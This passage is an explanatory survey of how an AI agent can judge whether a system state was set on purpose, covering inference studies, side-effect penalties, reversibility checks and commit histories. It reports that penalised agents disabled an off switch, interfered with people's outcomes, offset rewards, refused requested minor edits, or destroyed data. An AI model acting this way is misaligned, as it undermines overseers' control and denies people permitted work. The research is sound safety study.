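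The participants also took the physics into account. Two stacked blocks directly under the hole looked more natural to people who had learned the blocks were heavy, since light blocks tend to bounce off each other. Blocks far from the hole looked more natural when they were light and the box was tall. These differences were small, but they suggest that people considered how the arrangement could have come about as well as how tidy it looked.

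The model calculates only the denominator of the ratio. This probably works because a person can put a block almost anywhere in the box. The same shortcut would fail for the file with the random name.

#### Reconstructing what someone did

In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022) studied what people can work out from a pile of cookie crumbs. Participants saw a room drawn as a 7-by-7 grid, with up to three doors and a possible destination in each of three corners. Someone had walked through and dropped crumbs on one square. Participants judged which door the person had come in by and where they were going.

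The researchers' model considers every path the person might have taken, much as RLSP does:

P(crumbs | door, goal) = Σ P(crumbs | path) × P(path | door, goal).

The second factor favours short routes to the goal. The first is 0 if the path doesn't cross the crumbs. If it does, the first factor is 1 divided by the path's length, because the person could have dropped the crumbs anywhere along the way. Suppose two corners each have only one sensible route, one 5 squares long and the other 10, and both routes cross the crumbs. The crumbs are then twice as likely if the person took the shorter route.

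The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the average judgements of 40 participants across 23 rooms. A statistical model that used only the number of doors and the distances from the crumbs to the doors and corners reached 0.49. In a second experiment, 160 participants also saw which doors or corners the person had chosen on nine earlier visits. They combined these habits with the evidence from the crumbs roughly as the model did, with a correlation of 0.91. An agent can use a company's habits in the same way, for example by checking how often its engineers have left unlabelled servers running on purpose.

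Another 40 people drew the path they thought the person had taken. The doors and corners in their drawings closely matched the first group's judgements (0.89), which supports the idea that people reach these conclusions by reconstructing events. In the last experiment, participants saw two piles of crumbs and had to say whether one person or two had been in the room. The fit was weaker (0.76) and, with only 15 rooms, quite uncertain. An agent that finds two odd settings on a server similarly has to decide whether they came from one event or two.

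These correlations measure how well the model predicts people's judgements, not how often those judgements would be right about a real room. Lopez-Brau and colleagues also told the participants that somebody had been there, whereas part of the agent's task is to find out whether somebody had been on the server.

#### A chair in the doorway

Some arrangements exist mainly to influence whoever comes along next. A visitor can easily move a chair left in a doorway, but many people would take it as a request to use another door. Lopez-Brau and the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger proposed that people work this out by asking why someone would create such a small obstacle. Someone who wanted to physically block the doorway would have used something heavier, so the chair makes most sense as a message.

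In one experiment, 80 American adults saw two doors with the same kind of object, such as a chair, a plant or a pile of books. The object stood in the way at one door and to the side at the other. When asked at which door someone was trying to tell them something, 72.5% chose the one with the object in the way. In the next experiment, 160 participants each saw one door with an object and one without. When the object stood in the way, 87.5% thought it meant they should avoid that door. When it stood to the side, 60% thought so, which is not reliably different from guessing.

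The researchers repeated the test with 133 adults from the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in the Bolivian Amazon. About 86% thought the owner of a house wanted them to stay away if an object partly blocked the door, compared with 30% if it stood beside the door. So the inference doesn't seem to depend on American customs. When the object was a familiar warning sign (a traffic cone, construction tape or a barrier post), however, 93% of American participants avoided the door even if the object was only beside it.

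A further experiment tested the model's quantitative predictions. Participants saw maps on which a farmer had placed one to three boulders in front of some pomegranate trees to keep hikers away. They judged how much the farmer expected hikers to want the fruit and, in one version, how cooperative the farmer expected them to be. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with these judgements. The correlation fell to 0.29 when the model left out the trouble that the boulders caused the hikers, but only to 0.91 when it left out the farmer's own effort. People therefore seem to give more weight to an obstacle's effect on the next person than to the work of putting it there.

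Many cloud services offer deletion protection, a setting that blocks deletion of a server while it is on. Anyone with the right permissions can turn it off in seconds, so it can't stop a determined colleague. Someone who turned it on by hand probably wanted the next person to think again before deleting the server. However, a company may use a template that turns it on for every new server, in which case it is hardly any evidence that someone chose to protect a particular one.

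The experiments on doors and boulders assume that someone placed the object on purpose. Lopez-Brau points out that a wallet or an empty paper bag in a doorway would not usually look like a message, because somebody may have dropped it. An agent has to consider this possibility before it interprets what it finds.

### Signs an agent can check in software

Tidiness is a poor sign of human intention in software, because programs produce so much of it. *Traces of Our Past* (Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2024) describes research in which people stopped attributing order to a person, and sometimes reversed the inference, once a natural force such as gravity could explain it. A hundred servers with neatly numbered names probably came from a program. A person in a hurry probably named the server "exprot-new2", but they may have been running a quick test and forgotten about it. The name shows that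 somebody was involved, but not that they wanted the server to stay. The following signs are more useful because they are harder to produce by accident.

**A value that differs from the default.** Most software has many settings that most users have no reason to touch. In *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2015) studied the settings of thousands of customers of a commercial storage system and hundreds of users of two open-source projects. They concluded that the storage company could remove 51.9% of its settings, and simplify 19.7% of the rest, with little impact on existing users. This suggests that few customers relied on having changed those settings. An agent that finds one of them at its default value therefore has little reason to think anyone considered it.

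A changed value is much more informative than a default one. Suppose a setting that nobody has thought about still has its default value 98% of the time, while people who do think about it keep the default 40% of the time. A changed value is then 30 times as likely if someone thought about the setting as if nobody did (0.60/0.02), and a default value is about 0.4 times as likely (0.40/0.98). An agent that initially saw a 30% chance that someone had thought about the setting would raise its estimate to about 93% after finding a changed value and lower it to about 15% after finding the default. The default can't lower the estimate much further because some people consider it and decide that it is right.

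The agent has to compare the value with the correct default. When a new version of a program changes a default, an upgrade may keep the old value in the existing file. The value then looks as if somebody changed it, though nobody has touched it since installation. Installers also adjust some settings automatically to suit the machine's memory or location.

The more work something would have taken to create, the harder it is to explain as an accident. A crashed test can easily leave a server behind, but it is very unlikely to leave a script that collects figures from three databases and checks that the totals agree. The agent has to consider how much effort the author spent, though, because a long file is weaker evidence if an AI agent wrote it in a minute or somebody downloaded it.

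Manual changes to a server after its creation, such as enlarging its disk or repairing its script after a failure, show that someone had a reason to want it working at the time of the change. Its creation alone is weaker evidence, because the person who created it may have forgotten about it the next day. Automatic security updates don't count, since they also reach abandoned machines. The agent should therefore check whether a person or a scheduled program made each change.

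Suppose an unusual time limit of 37 seconds appears on forty servers. If each server had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting this value by accident, the chance of even three servers getting it independently would be one in a billion. The forty values therefore almost certainly have a common source, but that source may itself be an accident, such as a template in which someone typed 37 by mistake or a test value that nobody removed before copying the file.

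Jara-Ettinger and Schachner write that people treat two identical designs as stronger evidence of copying when the design is inefficient. Two people might independently find the best solution to a problem, but they are unlikely to arrive at the same bad one. Likewise, two teams may separately choose the same sensible time limit. But if their files share a needless setting and the same spelling mistake, one team probably copied the other, and the agent should look for the reason in the original file.

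A copied setting can be deliberate in one place and accidental in another. An engineer who copies a hundred lines from an online guide may want only three of them. The other 97 had a purpose on the guide writer's machine, but nobody chose them for the engineer's company.

An exception to a general rule that names a single item is usually among the strongest signs that the item's state is deliberate. Suppose a company has a rule that shuts down every server at night but exempts one by name. If nobody had considered that server, the general rule would have applied to it. Somebody had to know about the rule, notice what it would do to the server, and decide to prevent it. The sign is much weaker if the rule exempts every server whose name begins with "fin" and this one happens to match.

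### A calculation for the unlabelled server

Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.3 that somebody wanted the unlabelled server. It then finds that someone changed the server's clock from the default time zone to the company's local time when the server was new, and that a person logged in to it last January. The agent judges that the clock setting is 4 times as likely if the server is deliberate as if it is accidental, and the login twice as likely. These numbers are illustrative.

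The prior odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The clock setting raises them to 1.71, which is a probability of 0.63. The login doubles the odds to 3.43, and

3.43 / (1 + 3.43) ≈ 0.77.

This multiplication is correct only if the two signs are independent within each explanation. Suppose the records instead show that somebody changed the clock during the January login. Nobody could have changed the clock without logging in, so the login adds no evidence beyond the clock change. Its ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 0.63. In general, the agent should estimate how much more likely the second sign is under one explanation than under the other, given the first.

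The prior can lead to the same mistake. Deliberate servers are more likely to have a label, so this server's missing label is evidence of an accident. But if the agent got its 0.3 from the share of the company's unlabelled servers that turned out to be deliberate, the prior already includes this evidence. Counting the missing label again would make the probability that the server is deliberate too low.

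The result also depends on guesses the agent may find hard to justify. With the same two signs, a prior of 0.1 gives 0.47 and a prior of 0.5 gives 0.89. A prior of 0.3 with ratios of 2 and 1.5 gives 0.56. A company could improve the guesses by investigating a random sample of old servers and recording how often each sign appeared on the deliberate and the accidental ones. Without such data, it is better to read 0.77 as "probably deliberate" than as a precise measurement.

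### Mistaken and inconsistent authors

Even when someone clearly chose a state, the choice may be a poor guide to what they wanted. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, point out that most methods for inferring preferences treat people's errors as random noise. Real errors often follow a pattern. If someone smokes every day while wishing to quit, a method that expects only random errors will conclude that they want to smoke.

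Their model allows for two kinds of systematic error, the first of which is false belief. A person who walks towards a closed noodle shop may still like noodles and not know that the shop is closed. Similarly, an engineer might keep the server running because they believe it produces the year-end accounts, although a colleague moved that job elsewhere two years ago. The engineer is then keeping the server deliberately and does want working accounts, but the server does nothing to produce them.

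The second is inconsistency over time. In the model, people divide the value of a future outcome by a number that grows with the delay, for example 1 plus the number of days. They prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 feels like $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because these feel like about $3.44 and $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100.

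In one of Evans and colleagues' examples, a person eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that doesn't allow for inconsistent choices implies that the person prefers donuts. Their model allows for them and gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because the pattern fits someone who gives in to temptation when a donut is close by. People seem to reason similarly. The researchers showed 120 participants a person who had gone to the café twice before but stopped for a donut on the third trip, or who took a long way round to the café. Participants rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation in the first case and avoiding temptation as the best in the second.

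The same pattern can keep a server running for years. Suppose deleting it properly takes an engineer 60 points of tedious work and brings 100 points of benefit a month later, and the engineer discounts future work and benefits by dividing them by 1 plus the delay in months. Deleting it today feels like 60 points of work for 50 of benefit, so the engineer puts it off. Deleting it next month feels like 30 points of work for about 33 of benefit, so the engineer sincerely plans to do it then. When next month comes, the numbers are 60 and 50 again. An agent that sees the server still running after every monthly review may conclude that the engineer values it, when the engineer would be glad to find it gone.

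But once an agent allows for mistakes and inconsistency, almost any behaviour fits several sets of wishes. An engineer who keeps postponing a server's deletion may leave the same records as one who wants to keep it. The model in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* assigns each explanation a probability, which depends on how common the researchers assume each kind of error to be. The 0.59, for example, rises if they assume that random errors are rarer.

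### Deliberate but no longer needed

Suppose the agent has allowed for all this and still puts the probability that the server is deliberate at 0.77. The probability that anyone needs it today may be much lower. If 40% of the company's old deliberate servers are still in use, and something has come to rely on 5% of the accidental ones, the probability that this server is needed is

0.77 × 0.40 + 0.23 × 0.05 ≈ 0.32.

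These figures are also invented, but a real gap could easily be as large as the one between 0.77 and 0.32, because companies often start things on purpose and seldom go back to remove them.

The age of each sign therefore matters. The clock setting dates from when the server was new, so it is evidence that somebody once had a plan for the machine, but almost no evidence about whether that plan still applies. The January login is a weaker sign that the server is deliberate, but more relevant to whether anyone needs it now. Someone who logged in just after the end of the year may have been collecting the annual accounts, or checking whether it was safe to switch the server off.

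## Penalties that protect the existing state without explaining it

An agent that can't tell whether anyone wants the unlabelled server could skip the question and penalize itself for every change. It would then change something only if its task gave it a good enough reason. Side-effect penalties, such as the two that Shah and colleagues compared with RLSP, are based on this idea.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

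r(s, a) − β × d(s; s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, and s′ is the baseline state to which the penalty compares s. The deviation measure d gives the difference between the two states, and the weight β sets how much that difference matters. With a suitable weight, an agent crossing a room walks around a vase, because breaking it would save only a little time. It still breaks eggs when someone asks for an omelette, because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty. A flat ban on irreversible changes would prevent the agent from making the omelette.

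### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the state of the environment when the agent arrived. It works well if only the agent changes the environment. Krakovna and colleagues tested a case where other things change too, using a small grid world in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent has to reach a goal square, which it can do equally fast with or without touching the dish. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored. With two of the three deviation measures they tried, the agent took the dish off the belt to prevent this.

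An agent that is penalised whenever a system moves further from how the agent found it might stop an employee from deleting an old database. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference. They expect RLSP to interfere as well, since it also assumes that people have already arranged the starting state to suit themselves.

The inaction baseline is the state that would exist by now if the agent had done nothing. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to save it. But this baseline creates a different problem, which Krakovna and colleagues showed with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will break at the end of the belt, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. In the baseline the vase is broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore takes the vase off, collects the reward and puts the vase back on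 the belt to break, which is called offsetting. An agent that earned a reward for copying files off a failing disk could likewise delete the copies afterward.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. This baseline compares each action only with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized once for lifting the vase off the belt. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase intact, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it.

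A stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still whole after that step. When the vase later breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that last step. To catch this, the agent needs a model of the environment so it can simulate what would follow if it took the action and then did nothing, and compare this with doing nothing from the start. Researchers call these simulations inaction rollouts.

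Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline assumes something about how the world came to be well arranged. The starting state is a good baseline if people had already arranged things well before the agent arrived, and inaction is a good one if processes already under way will arrange them well. Stepwise inaction assumes that people and processes keep rearranging things in response to the agent. A penalty therefore rests on a general belief that the existing state is worth protecting, but it applies that belief equally to every part.

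### Measuring the deviation

The deviation measures in this research mostly depend on what the agent could still do afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps from x to y and the maximum is over all the agent's policies. The discount factor γ is at most 1. If γ is 0.99, a state five steps away has a reachability of about 0.95, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. If γ is 1, only the chance of ever getting there matters.

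The simplest measure is unreachability, 1 − R(s; s′), which reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the agent can't get back to the baseline. Breaking one vase is irreversible and already incurs the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred doesn't increase it.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a box that blocks the way to a goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box sideways and could push it back later, but the agent would then be standing on the other side of the box. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting state, so both get the full penalty and the agent takes the shorter one.

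Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all possible states x:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where |S| is the number of states. A box in the corner puts every state with the box elsewhere out of reach, so this route now costs more than the longer one.

Attainable utility, from Turner and colleagues, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other goals the agent might have had. In Krakovna and colleagues' notation, it is

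d(s; s′) = (1/|R|) × Σ |V(s′) − V(s)|,

where |R| is the number of auxiliary reward functions and V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s under each of them. Turner and colleagues generated these functions at random. Breaking a machine makes many goals harder to achieve, so even goals that have nothing to do with the designer's wishes tend to register the damage. In one grid world, five random functions were enough to prevent the side effect.

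The vertical bars mean that attainable utility counts gains as well as losses. This matters when someone is about to shut the agent down, because disabling the off switch increases what the agent can achieve, and a penalty on losses alone does not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents disabled the switch under the inaction baseline when relative reachability or attainable utility counted only losses. However, counting gains also increases the penalty for changes that people want, which penalties already discouraged in the apples and batteries tests.

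The following table summarises Krakovna and colleagues' results on the three grid worlds.

| Measure | Baseline | Sushi | Vase on belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Starting state | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Unreachability | Inaction | Succeeds | Succeeds only if γ = 1 | Fails |
| Unreachability | Stepwise inaction | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
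| Relative reachability | Inaction | Succeeds | Succeeds only if γ = 1 and it counts only losses | Succeeds |
| Relative reachability | Stepwise inaction | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Attainable utility | Starting state | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Attainable utility | Inaction | Succeeds | Fails, or mixed if it counts only losses | Succeeds |
| Attainable utility | Stepwise inaction | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

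Unreachability with the starting-state baseline passes the sushi test only because the penalty doesn't influence the agent's behavior. The agent can't restore the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1.

For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure of what the designer wanted, which the agent couldn't see. The table is therefore good evidence that a suitable weight exists in these worlds, but weak evidence that a designer could find it without already knowing the right behaviour. The researchers also gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing.

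### Keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give a reason for protecting what the agent could still do. People will probably want it to do something else in the same place later, and it can't put flowers in a broken vase. Their method adds a reward for being able to complete an unknown next task:

r_aux(s) = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × V_i(s).

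F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, and V_i(s) is the expected value of γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the agent would need to complete task i from state s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. In the simplest version, each possible state is equally likely to be the next goal.

This auxiliary reward causes interference on its own. Some possible future tasks involve the sushi, so the agent takes it from the customer. The 2020 paper formally defines an interference incentive by setting the reward for the current task to zero. The incentive exists if some policy then earns more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. With no task reward, only the auxiliary reward can give the agent a reason to depart from the baseline.

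The solution is to imagine a second agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only if the imaginary one could complete it too, and the amount depends on whichever agent would take longer. If the real agent is 3 steps from a goal and the imaginary one is 5 steps away, the credit is γ⁵. The imaginary agent let the customer eat the sushi, so the real one gets no credit for saving it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the interference incentive in worlds without chance events.

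They compared the method with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. The table below shows the average number of interferences or side effects per episode. The last two columns are for puzzles in which boxes stand between the agent and some coins.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
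| Return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Coins disappear when the agent collects them, so it can't return to the starting state and incurs no further penalty for jamming the boxes against a wall. The future-task reward still protects the boxes. But the exact calculation ran out of memory with only three boxes, and the neural network that replaced it left about one side effect per episode.

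The method compares the agent with one that has done nothing since the start of the task, because the stepwise baseline fails in another of the paper's examples. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty.

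Closing the door is also offsetting, but it is useful. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that no existing baseline encourages an agent to close the door while discouraging it from breaking the rescued vase. One proposal is to keep rewarding the agent as long as its task stays completed. They object that this reward might outweigh later side effects and would give the agent a reason to avoid being shut down.

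### The penalty for deleting the server

To apply relative reachability to the unlabelled server, suppose it can be in four states: running with its data, stopped with its data, deleted, or rebuilt empty. The agent can start, stop or delete it, and can build an empty replacement after deleting it. There is no backup. With γ = 1, the reachability of each state is as follows.

| From | Running with data | Stopped with data | Deleted | Rebuilt empty |
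|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running with data | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stopped with data | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deleted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the agent does nothing, the server keeps running, so the first row is the baseline. Stopping the server puts no state out of reach and costs 0. Deleting it puts two of the four states out of reach, so the deviation is

(1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2/4.

The figure is 2/4 whether the server produces the year-end accounts or a crashed test left it behind, because the calculation doesn't depend on who created the server, why, or what would fail without it. The penalty makes the agent cautious and steers it towards reversible changes, but gives it no information about the server's purpose. Turner and colleagues likewise produced cautious behaviour with random reward functions, which gave the agent no information about what its designers wanted.

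This matters most when stopping the server would do harm. Suppose deleting the server saves $480 a year, while stopping it saves $400 because the company still pays for the disk. The agent deletes the server if 480 − 0.5β is more than 400, so it deletes at any weight β below 160 and stops the server at higher weights. No weight makes it leave the server running, even if the server produces an export worth $5,000.

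Discounting changes this only slightly. If γ is 0.99, stopping the server has a deviation of 0.0025, because restarting it takes a step. The agent would then leave the server running only if the weight were above 160,000. But at that weight, it would not delete even a useless server unless that saved about $80,000.

As with RLSP's features, the penalty can protect the export only if the agent's description of the state includes it. The agent must also know that the server produces the export.

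The penalty also depends on how the agent describes the possible states. If the server could also hibernate with its data, the penalty for deletion would be 3/5 instead of 2/4, although the server would be no more important. A backup reduces the penalty to 0 if the agent treats a restored server as the same server. But if the description includes the disk's identifier, which changes when the agent restores the data, the original state is still lost. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others and learning these weights from people. That would make the penalty more sensible, but the agent would again need information about what people value.

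### Choosing the weight

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give the weight a more precise meaning. In their model, the agent doesn't know the true reward function and has a fixed chance p, at each step, of learning it from a person. The best policy then maximises the average reward over everything the person might want, minus a penalty for reducing what the agent could achieve after learning the truth. The weight on this penalty is p/(1 − p), which is about 0.11 if the agent expects to wait ten steps (p = 0.1) and 1 if it expects to wait two (p = 0.5). The weight is higher for the shorter wait because options are worth more when the agent will soon know which one it needs.

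To calculate either average, the agent needs a probability for each thing the company might want. If it assigns them all the same probability, the penalty is as uninformative as before. Evidence such as the server's clock setting and the January login could improve these probabilities, but the agent would then be inferring why the server exists again.

Designers often start with a large weight and reduce it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be so narrow that a single reduction takes the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. In the 2019 grid worlds, an agent with a weight above 1 never reached the goal. In the 2020 future-task experiments, the weight was the highest at which the agent could still complete its task. That rule is hard to apply to lowering a cloud bill, because the bill can always be lower and the task has no obvious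 point of completion. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the value functions with scores from a group of evaluators and adjust the weight as the agent works, based on how its earlier actions turned out.

Adjusting the penalty's weight cannot correct a deviation measure that counts the wrong thing. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. A high weight makes the agent shut the plant down, but it may still release toxic waste if the weight is lower.

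### Large systems and delayed harm

Relative reachability compares every state with every other. Twenty servers with four states each have about 1.1 trillion combined states (4²⁰), or about 10²⁴ pairs to compare. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a representative sample of states, but a sample could easily miss the one in which the year-end export works.

Attainable utility is easier to scale, because the agent only has to estimate how well it could do on a few auxiliary goals. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested it in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent earned points for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green patterns that its reward didn't include. The researchers used a single auxiliary reward function, which a neural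 network derived from random exploration.

The method can work well beyond tiny grids, but its results vary by task. In the task where new cells kept appearing by chance, the agent with the penalty caused 39% as much disturbance as an agent without it and earned 111% as much reward. In another task, the penalty prevented only about a quarter of the disturbance. A simple penalty on cells that differed from their starting state did much better there, but an agent with that penalty usually earned nothing in the task where new cells kept appearing.

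A company's systems are also harder to observe than a game. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that this is why impact penalties remain limited to fairly simple environments. An agent can't calculate how an action changes a state it sees only in part, and hidden dependencies are in the part it can't see.

Delayed harm makes this worse. Turner and colleagues' 2019 agents looked nine steps ahead. An agent that stops the server in June would have to simulate the company until the end of the year to discover that the accounts would be missing. Krakovna and colleagues' rollouts have no fixed end, but they discount later effects. If one step is a day and γ is 0.99, a lasting failure that starts 180 days from now counts about 16% as much as one that starts today.

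Doing nothing may also be a poor standard of comparison for an agent that keeps something running. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. The penalty wouldn't discourage the agent from spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, if an agent renews a website's security certificates, the site will fail when the agent stops working.

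### Penalties and reversibility for language-model agents

Developers have used simple versions of these penalties to train language models that edit code. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) trains a model to repair programs and penalises it for changing more of the original than other correct repairs do. The penalty uses a starting-state baseline and measures deviation by the size of the edit. It applies only once enough of the model's attempts at a problem are correct, so that the model doesn't learn to avoid necessary edits. *AiXapply* (2026) trains a model to insert a given change into a file, and penalises side effects with a weight of 0.35 and incomplete edits with a weight of 0.25. This method relies on having the correct final file for each training example, which an agent at work doesn't have.

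Choosing a weight is a problem here too. In *CROCODIL* (2026), a reward for staying similar to the original code kept a model's edits within the part it was supposed to change, but the model also became more likely to refuse requested changes that seemed too minor.

For agents that use other tools, recent work mostly checks whether the agent could undo each action instead of calculating over all states. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use hand-written rules about which actions reverse which to look for a sequence of steps that would undo each proposed action. Their system gives the sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step and blocks the action if that score is below 0.8. They tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company.

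Average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six models scored 0.11 to 0.18 points higher on the airline tasks, but the model with the highest airline score dropped from 0.66 to 0.54 on those tasks and from 0.38 to 0.17 on the shop tasks. Scores may have fallen because customers often want something irreversible, such as a cancellation, and a check for reversibility can't distinguish a requested cancellation from a mistaken one. Task reward doesn't measure how much harm the system prevented.

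Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, label each tool by whether it reads, writes or makes an irreversible change. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipients may have read it. A program can then check a record of the agent's actions for destructive steps that the user hadn't confirmed. Small models learned to ask for confirmation with the tools they had trained on, but did so much less often with new ones, apparently because they had associated the habit with the tools' names. OpenAI trained its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to avoid destroying data, noting that an instruction as simple as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to run a dangerous command.

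Saving copies of the state makes more actions reversible. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent roll back its changes on local and remote machines. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for fully undoing an action: there must be a complete record of the earlier state, the agent must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Stopping a server can meet the first two conditions but fail the third, for example if the bank never received a payment file and has already charged the company a late fee.

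Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools for AI agents into five classes of reversibility. Their labels are drafts. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of the tools with AI assistance, the new rating matched the old one for only 75. Part of the disagreement was about whether outsiders might have seen a change and who could reverse it. So even people who look closely at a tool may disagree about whether an action is reversible.

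Another test had someone else edit a file after the agent did. Restoring the agent's saved copy brought back the original text exactly but erased the other person's work. In a database test, removing a table the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added, and left the database looking just as it had before the agent's changes. This is the interference problem from the sushi belt, because the agent treats the starting state as correct even after other people have made changes. Merging kept both sets of edits when they were in separate paragraphs, but someone still had to decide between overlapping edits.

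## Written records of why something was done, and asking people

A changed clock and a login are only indirect evidence of why a server exists. Sometimes the person who set it up wrote down the reason, and an agent that finds the note can stop guessing. The note is rarely attached to the server, so the agent has to know where to look.

### Tracing a line back to its reason

Most software teams keep their code, and often their configuration, in a version control system such as Git, which stores every past version. Each saved set of changes, called a commit, has a short message from its author. Longer explanations are usually elsewhere. Pull requests (proposals to add commits to the shared code) contain the reviewers' discussion, and issue trackers hold bug reports and requests. Some teams also write decision records, short notes on a choice, its alternatives and its expected consequences.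 After an outage, many teams write an incident report on what went wrong and what they changed to prevent a repeat.

Suppose an agent finds a line that makes a program wait two seconds before each request to a payment company. Git's "blame" command shows which commit last changed each line. Here it might show "Reformat files", a commit that only altered the spacing. The agent repeats the command on the version before that and finds an older commit, "Fix checkout errors (#412)". The number identifies a pull request, where a comment links to an incident report about several hundred orders that the payment company rejected because the requests arrived too fast. The agent now knows the line's purpose and can check whether the payment company still has that limit.

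This chain often breaks. If someone copied the code from another repository without its history, every line seems to date from the day it was copied. Links to old issues stop working when a company changes its issue tracker. A server created by hand has no commit. AWS logs who created it, but its default event history goes back only 90 days, so the entry for a three-year-old server is gone unless the company stored its logs for longer.

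A language model can do much of the tracing. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) used one to study how the makers of four open-source coding agents had changed what those agents send to their models. The language model identified the commits behind each change, and a separate program confirmed that every commit it named lay between the two releases in question. This check rules out invented commits, but the language model can still choose a real commit from the right period that wasn't behind the change. The study then took the reasons for the changes from the commit messages, pull requests, reviews and linked issues.

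### How often the reason is there

For *What Makes a Good Commit Message?*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022) read 1,597 commit messages from five popular Java projects. On average, about 56% explained both what had changed and why, 28% explained only what, and 12% only why. One of the few that explained neither was "Kent & Erich patch swallowing in Merlin". The share of messages that explained both ranged from about 42% to 82% across the projects.

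Tian and colleagues used a generous standard for these figures. They counted a link to an issue or pull request as a reason, and they also accepted messages where the reason was obvious, such as fixing a typo.

*Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter standard to 63 commits from the same collection. It distinguished the goal of a change, which is what the developer wanted to achieve, from the need, which is why anyone wanted it. One commit message reads "Dropping ALPN support", which is a goal. (ALPN lets a program and a server agree on how to communicate.) The need came from a bug in Android 4.4 that could crash programs that used ALPN. Developers had explained this in two issues that the message doesn't mention.

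The researchers found the goal of 61 commits but the need behind only 34. The need appeared in the commit message for 10 of those 34, and only in other records for the remaining 24.

| Type of record | Number examined | Number with any rationale, including goals | Sentences that gave a need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages | 63 | 61 | 14 |
| Pull requests | 49 | 42 | 28 |
| Issues | 24 | 18 | 39 |
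| Comments in the code | 141 | 12 | 5 |
| Code reviews | 14 | 2 | 0 |

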